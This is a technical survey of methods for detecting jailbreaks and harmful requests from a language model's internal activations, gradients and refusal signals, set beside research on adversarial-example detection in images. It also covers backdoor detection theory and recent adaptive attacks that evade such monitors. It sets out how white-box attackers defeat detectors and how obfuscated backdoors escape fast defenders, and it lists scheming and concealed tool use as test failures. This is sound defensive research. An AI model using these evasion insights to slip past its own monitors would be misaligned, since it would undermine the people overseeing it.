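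Commercial guard models have probably been trained on examples of every known failure, so for MOOD, Feng and colleagues trained their own. They used 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added an anomaly score to the guard model's score and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall for Gemma 2 9B on the seven excluded failures.

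| Excluded failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
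| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues' averages, from 38.8% to 45.7%, are higher because they include an eighth set, of unsafe conversations like those in training. Mahalanobis distance added more than perplexity on average, mostly because of jailbreaks and the two kinds of deception about tools. Whether it works better with or without perplexity is unclear. On the public *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, the version without perplexity leads 46.7% to 46.5%, again with the eighth set included.

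Every combination in the table almost entirely missed three of the seven failures. Insecure code and deceptive function calls hardly stood out, which is surprising because they look very different from ordinary chat to a human reader. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can fail to separate inputs whose differences didn't matter in its training data.

They also offer a geometric explanation for which failures the Mahalanobis score helps with. In a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B, the activations of familiar conversations lie mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. Relative to the guard model's own recall, the score helped most with failures far from that line, such as insecure code, much as $(1, -1)$ stands out more than $(2, 2)$ in the example above. But recall rose by more percentage points for sycophancy, which lies close to the line (from 55.7% to 62.2%),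 than for insecure code (from 0% to 3.2%), so the explanation seems weaker than it first appears.

Adding the Mahalanobis score helped less when false alarms had to be very rare. It raised average recall across all eight sets from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false-positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%.

Most of the improvement in recall depended on labels. Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the activations of the guard model, which they had trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Mean recall on the seven failures rose from 31.3% to 38.1% with these activations, but to at most 32.7% with those of the original pretrained model. The distance formula uses no harmful examples, but the guard model had learned from labelled ones, so the best version is unsupervised only in a loose sense. None of those examples came from the seven failures in the test.

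### Traces of refusal

HiddenDetect, a detector for models that take both images and text, relies on the guess that a model begins to refuse internally even if it ends up complying. Its designers gave the model harmful prompts and collected the words common in its refusals. They then checked which words the model's hidden states mapped to, added any new refusal words to the list, and repeated this until they found no more. The published list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "deadly".

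At each layer $l$, the detector takes the activation of the prompt's last token and multiplies it by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose its next word. The result, $z_l$, has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The refusal vector $r$ has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 everywhere else. The layer's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} z_{l,i}}{\sqrt{k}\, \lVert z_l \rVert},$$

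where $R$ is the set of $k$ refusal words. $F_l$ is high when the refusal words have large values compared with the rest of the vocabulary. This differs from the refusal direction in activation space, which researchers usually find by comparing activations from harmful and harmless prompts.

The detector uses only some of the layers. To choose them, the designers ran a few safe and unsafe prompts through the model and subtracted the average safe score from the average unsafe score at each layer. They kept the layers between the first and last where this gap was larger than at the final layer. A prompt's overall score is the area under its $F_l$ curve across those layers.

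Choosing the layers takes very few examples but has a large effect on detection. In an ablation on a set of jailbreaks delivered through images, *HiddenDetect* reports an AUROC of 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 (no better than guessing) without the chosen ones. Some of the unsafe examples used to choose the layers put the harmful request inside an image, as did some of the test attacks. The detector therefore arguably fails even the loosest definition of "unsupervised", although nobody trained a classifier.

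The central assumption holds less well for jailbreaks, the prompts that a defender most needs to catch. The same work found that jailbreaks produce weaker refusal signals than direct requests, and that these signals peak at later layers. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late.

### Gradients

Gradients offer another way to detect a suppressed refusal. GradSafe pairs each prompt $x$ with a reply $y$ that goes along with the request, and computes how the model's weights $\theta$ would have to change to make that reply more likely. *Revisiting JBShield* describes its score as the cosine similarity between this gradient and a reference gradient $\bar g$ from known harmful prompts:

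$$s(x) = \cos\big(g(x), \bar g\big), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_\theta\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

GradSafe assumes that agreeing to any harmful request produces similar gradients in the model's weights, whereas agreeing to a harmless one does not. It requires no training but needs examples of harm, so it is unsupervised only in the loosest sense. Researchers disagree about how to classify it, too. *HiddenDetect* lists it as "training-free", while Zhang and colleagues list it among the detectors that need jailbreak data.

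Gradient Cuff needs no jailbreak data, according to the same comparison by Zhang and colleagues. It defines a refusal loss, which measures how readily the model refuses a prompt, and tests both the value of this loss and the size of its gradient. The gradient tends to be larger for malicious prompts than for harmless ones. The defender needs only a way to recognise refusals and thresholds for the two tests, so this detector is close to "unsupervised" in the strictest sense.

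A simplified model shows why two tests might be useful. Suppose the probability of refusal is $r = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ depends smoothly on the prompt. The size of its gradient is then

$$\lVert \nabla r \rVert = r(1-r)\,\lVert \nabla z \rVert.$$

The factor $r(1-r)$ is 0.25 when the probability of refusal, $r$, is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $r$ is 1% or 99%. A blatantly harmful request has a small gradient, but the first test catches it because the model refuses. The second test is for prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying. A jailbreak that made compliance almost certain could pass both tests, so the method depends on most jailbreaks staying closer to the boundary than that.

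*HiddenDetect* compares these detectors on four sets of harmful prompts, two with text only and two with images. The table gives the average AUROC for three models.

| Detector | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.716 |
| GradSafe | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |

The detectors that look for suppressed refusals all beat perplexity. The size of HiddenDetect's lead is less certain, because its designers ran the test and because AUROC can be high even when recall is poor at low false-positive rates. In the image tests, the harmless and harmful examples also came from different datasets, so a detector could score well by telling the datasets apart.

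### Paths across layers and conversation turns

All of these scores can miss how activations change. MTK and Representation Trajectory Verification, the detector from *Revisiting JBShield*, compare a prompt's path through the layers with the paths of harmless prompts. Detectors can also track changes over a conversation, where an attacker may spread a harmful request across messages that each look innocent.

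Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, recorded one activation $v_t$ at each user turn $t$, always from the same layer, and computed the step from the previous turn, $\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$. Five numbers then describe the path so far:

- the length of the latest step, $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert$
- the cosine similarity between $v_t$ and $v_{t-1}$
- the total path length, $C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert$
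- the change in step length, $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert - \lVert \Delta_{t-1} \rVert$
- the average step length, $C_t/(t-1)$

For instance, if the activations at three turns were $(4, 0)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(0, 3)$, the steps would have lengths 3 and 4. At the third turn, the five features would be 4, 0.6, 7, 1 and 3.5. The assumption is that an attacker who builds trust, changes the subject and then escalates will move the activations further than an ordinary user does. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness".

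Computing the five features requires no labels, but the detector that uses them is fully supervised. Its inputs are the five features and the 5,376 entries of the current activation, which go into XGBoost, a method that trains a large set of decision trees. The detector was trained on 1,125 synthetic conversations with every turn labelled as benign, pivoting towards an attack, or adversarial. On 797 other synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the five features raised the share of attacks detected from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% false positives.

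The path features alone did not make a usable detector. Classifiers trained only on these features caught 87% to 93% of attacks, but they also flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. One likely reason is that total path length can only grow, so a long harmless conversation may have as long a path as a short attack. An untrained threshold on path length would probably do no better.

Even the full classifier, when trained only on synthetic conversations, flagged 99.1% of harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. After Kulkarni added labelled real chats and a third dataset to the training set, the best version detected 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false positives on a mixed test set. When each conversation had a single label instead of more detailed ones, false positives rose to between 50% and 59%.

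### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The failure on real chats shows that a trained detector can misclassify unfamiliar traffic as an attack. An anomaly detector is designed to flag unfamiliar traffic, so it risks the same error whenever users do something new but harmless.

Feng and colleagues measured this by machine-translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis score added, even though the threshold allowed only 1% false positives on familiar conversations.

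A small amount of unfamiliar traffic can roughly double the number of false alarms. A service might receive a million harmless prompts a day, with 1% coming from a new group of users whose prompts the detector flags at that 98.4% rate. The new group would produce 9,840 false alarms a day, about as many as the other 990,000 prompts combined.

The usual remedy is to check such cases and add them to the reference data. Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations, and the false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%. This works because the new examples widen the cloud of ordinary activations. If a small share $p$ of the reference data lies at a point whose squared distance was $D$, its new squared distance is roughly

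$$\frac{D}{1 + pD},$$

which can never exceed $1/p$. In the two-feature example, moving a tenth of the reference data to $(1, -1)$ would cut that point's squared distance from 10 to about 5.

However, widening the cloud makes everything in that direction look more ordinary, whether or not it is harmful, so a dangerous request in Swahili would also become harder to detect. Average recall on MOOD stayed at 44.8% after the change, but this figure doesn't measure that effect because none of MOOD's unsafe test sets consists of Swahili conversations. The defender also has to notice the false alarms and decide that they are harmless, which amounts to labelling them.

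Autoencoders have the same problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 when the test included unfamiliar harmless data. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. The work's own method, RCS, compares each activation with two clouds instead of one. In its Mahalanobis form, the score is essentially

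$$s(h) = D_{\text{harmless}}(h) - D_{\text{harmful}}(h),$$

so an activation that is far from both clouds no longer counts as harmful merely because it is strange. RCS first learns a projection that brings out safety-related differences, and computes the distances there.

Suppose the harmful cloud in the two-feature example has its centre at $(3, 3)$ and the same shape as the harmless one. The point $(1, -1)$ has a squared distance of 10 from the harmless cloud and 20 from the harmful one. Its contrastive score is 10 − 20 = −10, so it passes. The point $(3, 3)$ scores 10 − 0 = 10, so the detector flags it.

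This solves the false-alarm problem by giving up most of what made the detector unsupervised. As *SALLIE* points out, RCS uses labelled malicious examples. And when the two clouds have the same shape, the squared terms cancel and leave

$$s(h) = 2(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the centres of the harmless and harmful clouds. This is a linear probe. It has a linear probe's blind spot too: if $(1, -1)$ were a new kind of attack instead of a new kind of innocent request, it would still score −10 and pass. From the activation alone, no formula can tell which it is.

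Detectors based on refusal are less likely to react to a prompt simply because it is unfamiliar, but they may react to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. A safety-trained model sometimes refuses such questions itself, and a detector that measures its leaning towards refusal then makes the same mistake. HiddenDetect's word list may add to this, since "criminal" and "deadly" are natural words in a harmless answer about crime or disease. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.868 on XSTest, a test set whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, compared with 0.976 on the other text-only set. Zhang and colleagues rate HiddenDetect and GradSafe as not robust to alarming but harmless prompts, and Gradient Cuff as robust.

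## What did research on image classifiers establish first?

Researchers tested detectors against informed attackers on image classifiers before they turned to language models. These attackers used adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that such changes can reduce even a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

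Small changes can do this because they add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives them all weights of the same size, and someone nudges every number up or down by the same tiny amount. Random nudges mostly cancel, so together they typically move the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as a single nudge would. An attacker who chooses each direction to suit the weights moves it 3,072 times as far. (Real classifiers are not linear, so this is only part of the explanation.)

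By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, and researchers were trying to detect and reject the images instead. The attacker then had to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, much as a jailbreaker has to get harmful output without being detected.

### Ten detectors, tested again

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten defences from seven papers on two standard datasets, MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector and attackers who knew everything about it. Where only the fully informed attacker succeeded, they also tried an attacker who knew the detection method but not the detector's parameters.

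None of the ten detectors withstood a fully informed attacker. They differed mainly in how much the attacker had to alter an image to evade them. Carlini and Wagner measured this as the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. A larger distance means a more visible change.

Three of the detectors were secondary classifiers trained to tell generated adversarial examples from ordinary images. One design added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, and another used a separate network that took the image as input. The third used activations from the classifier's inner layers, so it is the most similar to today's probes. On MNIST, the first two caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them, but an attacker who knew about them evaded both every time. The activation-based detector caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that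 still ignored the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Hiding the trained parameters hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a model with the extra class on each half, and gave the attacker only one of the models. Attacks built on that model worked on the other 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than in the same experiment without a detector. This fits the later finding by Aremu and colleagues that an attacker who retrains a probe on a language model recovers much the same direction.

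The other defences relied mainly on statistics of the images or the network. Several used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a dataset by how much the data vary along them. One detector flagged images that made unusual use of the lowest-ranked directions, where ordinary images hardly vary, an idea similar to the one behind the Mahalanobis distance. The detector worked on MNIST against attackers who did not know about it, but only because the digits have a blank border whose pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and standard attacks altered those pixels. An attacker could evade it by not changing the image along the lowest-ranked directions. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no difference to detect.

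A related defence let the classifier use only the top 25 components. This made the network nearly three times as hard to attack, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to attack. Another defence applied principal component analysis to activations and then trained linear classifiers on the result, so it was a trained detector. Its first stage caught 62% of MNIST attacks made without knowledge of the detector, but it also flagged 37% of ordinary images.

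Tests of whole distributions did no better. One checked whether a batch of images came from the same distribution as ordinary images, and it failed to detect adversarial CIFAR-10 images even when given 10,000 at once.

A density estimate was more useful, at least on digits. It compared an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that had the same label, and flagged images with few close neighbours. An attacker who knew about the detector had to alter MNIST digits almost twice as much to evade it. But an attacker with just 5% of the training data could build a copy of the detector and use it to evade the real one just as easily, so an anomaly detector may be easier to copy than its dependence on reference data suggests. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate rated the adversarial image as more ordinary than the unaltered image 80% of the time.

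The detector that raised costs most used randomness. It ran the classifier $L = 30$ times, switched off a random set of units each time (a technique called dropout), and measured how much the output probabilities $F_r(x)$ varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\right\rVert^2.$$

If every run gives the same answer, $U$ is zero. If half the runs give $(1, 0)$ and half give $(0, 1)$, $U$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The attacker can't predict which units will be off, so the image has to fool nearly every version of the network. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then redesigned the attack, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

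The table compares the average distortion that an informed attacker needed.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.10 |
| Separate network reading the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| Network reading activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.34 |
| Density estimate | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.86 |
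| Random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.80 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 |

Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, although even the fivefold distortion on CIFAR-10 was invisible to people. (They also describe its MNIST distortion as the largest in the study, but their own figure for the density estimate is slightly higher.)

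They rated the secondary networks as the least effective, and suggested that if adversarial examples can fool one network, it makes sense that they can fool a classifier and a detector together. Most of the unsupervised statistics failed too, and dropout's advantage came from its randomness, which a designer could also add to a trained detector, so these results don't show that unsupervised statistics are better in general.

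### Robust, or just hard to search?

An attacker with full access to the system usually searches by gradient. They compute how each small change to the image would affect the scores, take a step in the best direction, and repeat. A defence can break this search without becoming more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, if a designer rounds a detector's score to the nearest hundredth, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere and the search has no direction to follow, but nearly every image that evaded the old detector still evades the new one. Gradient masking matters for language models too, because some of their detectors, such as MTK with its ranks, contain steps without useful gradients.

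*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. New attacks that worked around the masking defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Signs of masking include black-box attacks beating white-box ones, random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient search misses, and attacks sometimes failing even with no limit on how much they may change the image. These results show that something is wrong with the test, because giving an attacker more information or freedom should never make attacks less successful.

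Two years later, nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences and circumvented every one, using only well-known tools. One defence deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest activations in each layer, so that tiny changes to an image switched different units on and off. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples. Attacks that didn't depend on the exact gradient cut this to 0.16%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

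The thirteen also included detectors of both kinds. One unsupervised detector checked whether a classifier's scores stayed stable when it added random noise to the image. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to zero, so the detector flagged their adversarial images less often than it flagged real photographs. Using ten kinds of noise instead of one lowered the detection rate for an earlier version of the attack from 17% to 10%, because the defender had to loosen each test's threshold to keep the total number of false alarms fixed. Another unsupervised detector combined noise with a measure of how easily the image could be turned into an adversarial example, and its detection rate also fell to zero.

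A trained detector did somewhat better. It used one network per class, trained on attacks against the detectors themselves. At a 5% false positive rate, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, and doubted that further effort would lower it much. This reversed the order from 2017, probably because the earlier networks were trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, while these were trained on new ones generated throughout training. The better version was still less robust than ordinary adversarial training with no detector.

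These failures happened mostly because designers reused attacks that had worked on older defences, or gave the attack a goal that didn't match what evasion required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AI agents have since automated some of them. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best group of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of real ones. Current models are much stronger than those tested, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

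### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed how to identify implausible claims about detectors without attacking the detectors. In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

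The proof turns such a detector into a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and use the label of $x'$.

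A label from step 1 must be correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and the detector never gives a wrong label there. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image first, but that image also has the correct label, because the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

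If the detector is robust on 75% of images at distance $\varepsilon$, the classifier is therefore robust on at least 75% at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that rejects an image whenever some other image within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different label. The detector would accept a wrongly labeled attacked image at distance $\varepsilon$ only if everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it got the same wrong label. But the point halfway back to the original is within that range, and by assumption the classifier labels it correctly. The detector also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier isn't robust.

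Both constructions require searching all the images in a region, which is far too slow to run. The result is still informative because the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classification seems limited more by data than by computation. If he is right, anyone who claims a very robust detector is implicitly claiming a breakthrough in robust classification.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One was reported to be robust on 75% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier that is 75% robust at 1.45, but the best known classifier was only 30% robust. Another was reported to work well on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace a 3 with a real 8. Most of the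 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The detector based on noisy scores passed because it claimed 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier reached, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

Robustness claims backed by a mathematical proof closely match the theory. A certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37% when the limit was 8/255. The option to reject inputs seems to double the size of the change a model can withstand, with little other benefit.

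### Why the proof does not cover language models

The proof needs an original input, a correct label for it and a limit on how far the attacker can move from it. It doesn't hold even for attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Jailbreaks have none of the three. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was, so an attacker doesn't have to stay close to any particular prompt.

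An image detector rejects an input to avoid choosing among labels, and the theorem limits how much that helps. A detector of harmful requests, however, is already a classifier with two labels, harmful and harmless, so converting it into a classifier would achieve nothing.

Research on image classifiers leaves open whether detection is easier or harder for language models. An attacker on a language model has far more freedom, but has to search over discrete text, where gradients are much less useful. Rando and colleagues note that people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same failure on an image classifier. Rando and colleagues also note that even defending against small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

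### A game with a hidden trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when detection is possible at all, without assuming that the attacker makes small changes to an input. They studied backdoors, hidden changes to a model that make it behave differently on a secret trigger. Their model is a function that answers 0 or 1, and the game has four steps:

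1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

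The defender gets a full description of the function, as an internal detector would. The order of the steps matters because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing $f$ could pick a "clean" function with an oddity at the trigger, then remove the oddity to make $f^*$. For some classes of functions, the two cases would then look identical, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computation, the answer depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, $d$: the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

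$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection is nearly certain if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender labels a random sample of inputs using the function they received, learns a new function from the sample, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any input that the attacker altered, so most of the votes come from clean data. The best learning method then errs on at most 0.5% of new inputs, and the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning the game.

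### Possible in principle, but too slow

The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. If a fast learning algorithm exists for the class, the defender can use it instead, so any class that is easy to learn is also easy to defend. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is roughly everything a computer can calculate quickly.

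In their construction, the clean function produces answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function flips the answer only on the trigger. To build it, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" version, which gives the same answers on every other input but can't practically be used to work out the original answer on the trigger. The attacker then scrambles the code of both functions with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, which hides the special case. With $n$-bit inputs, $\varepsilon$ is only $2^{-n}$, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but no fast method can extract the evidence needed to do so.

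Similar results exist for language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, again under a cryptographic assumption, that a model and an attacker who share a secret key can exchange harmful prompts that no fast prompt filter can tell from innocent ones. This is a problem for filters that only read text, but an internal detector reads a model that holds the key, so the theorem doesn't directly rule out detection by that route.

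Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training seems unlikely to produce cryptography of this kind by accident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a stronger argument about backdoors that an attacker installs through training. If the attacker's procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender can rerun it to train a detector. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, so the argument applies only to trained detectors, and only where such examples exist.

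The random trigger is also a poor match for jailbreaks, since a jailbreaker chooses the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a setting in which the attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution, and shows that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues were concerned about a different threat, a model that behaves well in training but later behaves badly on rare inputs. The trigger isn't guaranteed to be random in that case either, and relearning the model might reproduce the same bad behaviour.

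They were therefore most interested in defences that examine how a function computes its answer. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the defender only has to count the tests and raise an alarm if there were too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-60}$. If the trigger reaches a leaf after $a$ questions in the clean tree and $b$ in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of inputs, so $a + b$ is at least 60. But a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep in the clean tree, so $b$ is almost certainly above 30. An alarm set at 30 questions therefore catches nearly every trigger and almost never goes off by mistake.

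This unsupervised internal detector provably works against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. It needs no examples of triggers and takes no longer than running the tree once. It succeeds because a tree can treat a rare input differently only by checking many conditions.

Attackers can hide backdoors more easily in other kinds of function. For Boolean formulas, which combine inputs through AND and OR gates, a natural equivalent would be to flag any input that produces a rare pattern at some gate. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula that changes the answer on only one input out of $2^n$. Every gate in it receives each possible pattern at least one time in eight on random inputs, so this check would not flag the trigger. A defender might still find the backdoor by first rewriting the formula in a simpler form, but nobody has yet turned that idea into a general defence.

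## Which kind holds up better against an attacker who knows it?

In 2026, two research teams attacked trained and largely untrained detectors side by side on language models, and neither kind held up consistently better. Most of the detectors failed almost completely. Whether a detector held up depended more on the type of attack and the target model than on whether it had learned from labels.

### Four detectors on two models

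In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested four existing detectors against a white-box attacker targeting Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, two open models from 2023. Llama-2 refuses harmful requests far more readily than Vicuna. For each detector, the team set a threshold that flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detector at that threshold on 500 adaptive attacks and 500 harmless prompts.

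Two of the four detectors, HSF and SaP, are trained classifiers. HSF is a small neural network that takes the last token's final-layer activation as input. SaP learns a set of flat boundaries around the layer 20 activations of safe prompts and flags anything outside them. HiddenDetect and GradSafe don't train a classifier, but both use some harmful examples, so neither is strictly unsupervised.

The table gives each detector's recall under adaptive attack and the joint evasion rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful output without being detected. The first column of figures gives recall on Llama-2 against an ordinary version of the same attack, which did not account for the detector.

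| Detector | Kind | Llama-2: ordinary recall | Llama-2: adaptive recall | Llama-2: joint evasion | Vicuna: adaptive recall | Vicuna: joint evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Untrained | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Untrained | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| HSF | Trained | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | Trained | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |

On Llama-2, trained detectors had both the best and the worst recall under attack. Joint evasion on that model averaged 55% for the trained pair and 64% for the untrained pair, so the trained pair held up better. On Vicuna the order reversed, with 91% for the trained pair and 86% for the untrained pair.

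HSF's 28% is also less impressive than it looks, because HSF caught only 38% of the ordinary attacks, or 31% according to another table in the same work. Adaptation may have lowered its detection rate only a little because the rate was already low.

The zeros on Vicuna also need careful interpretation, because three of the four detectors did little better than guessing against the ordinary attack on that model. GradSafe, HSF and SaP had AUROCs of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, while HiddenDetect had 0.95. Only HiddenDetect's result on Vicuna therefore clearly shows an attacker defeating a detector that had worked.

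Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to detectors that watch a single layer, which lets the attacker hide harmful activity in the others. This explanation fits HSF and SaP but not HiddenDetect, because the version they tested combined scores from layers 16 to 29 and still fell to 4% and 0%.

These figures are approximate. With 200 calibration prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and false-positive rates on the test prompts ranged from 3% to 9%. For each detector, the team reported the attack that most often produced harmful output. Another attack might have evaded the detector more often despite producing harmful output less often, so the worst-case rate of joint evasion could be higher than reported.

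### False alarms on harmless prompts

Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms on Llama-2 with prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. They kept the thresholds set on ordinary prompts, then added prompts like those in OR-Bench, labelled harmless, to each detector's training data and tested again. This comparison includes Gradient Cuff, the closest of the five detectors to being strictly unsupervised.

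| Detector | Kind | False alarms | False alarms after adding examples | Change in recall on ordinary attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Unsupervised | 12% | 8% | 90% to 85% |
| GradSafe | Untrained | 9% | 8% | 71% to 67% |
| HiddenDetect | Untrained | 6% | 4% | 83% to 80% |
| HSF | Trained | 32% | 27% | 38% to 23% |
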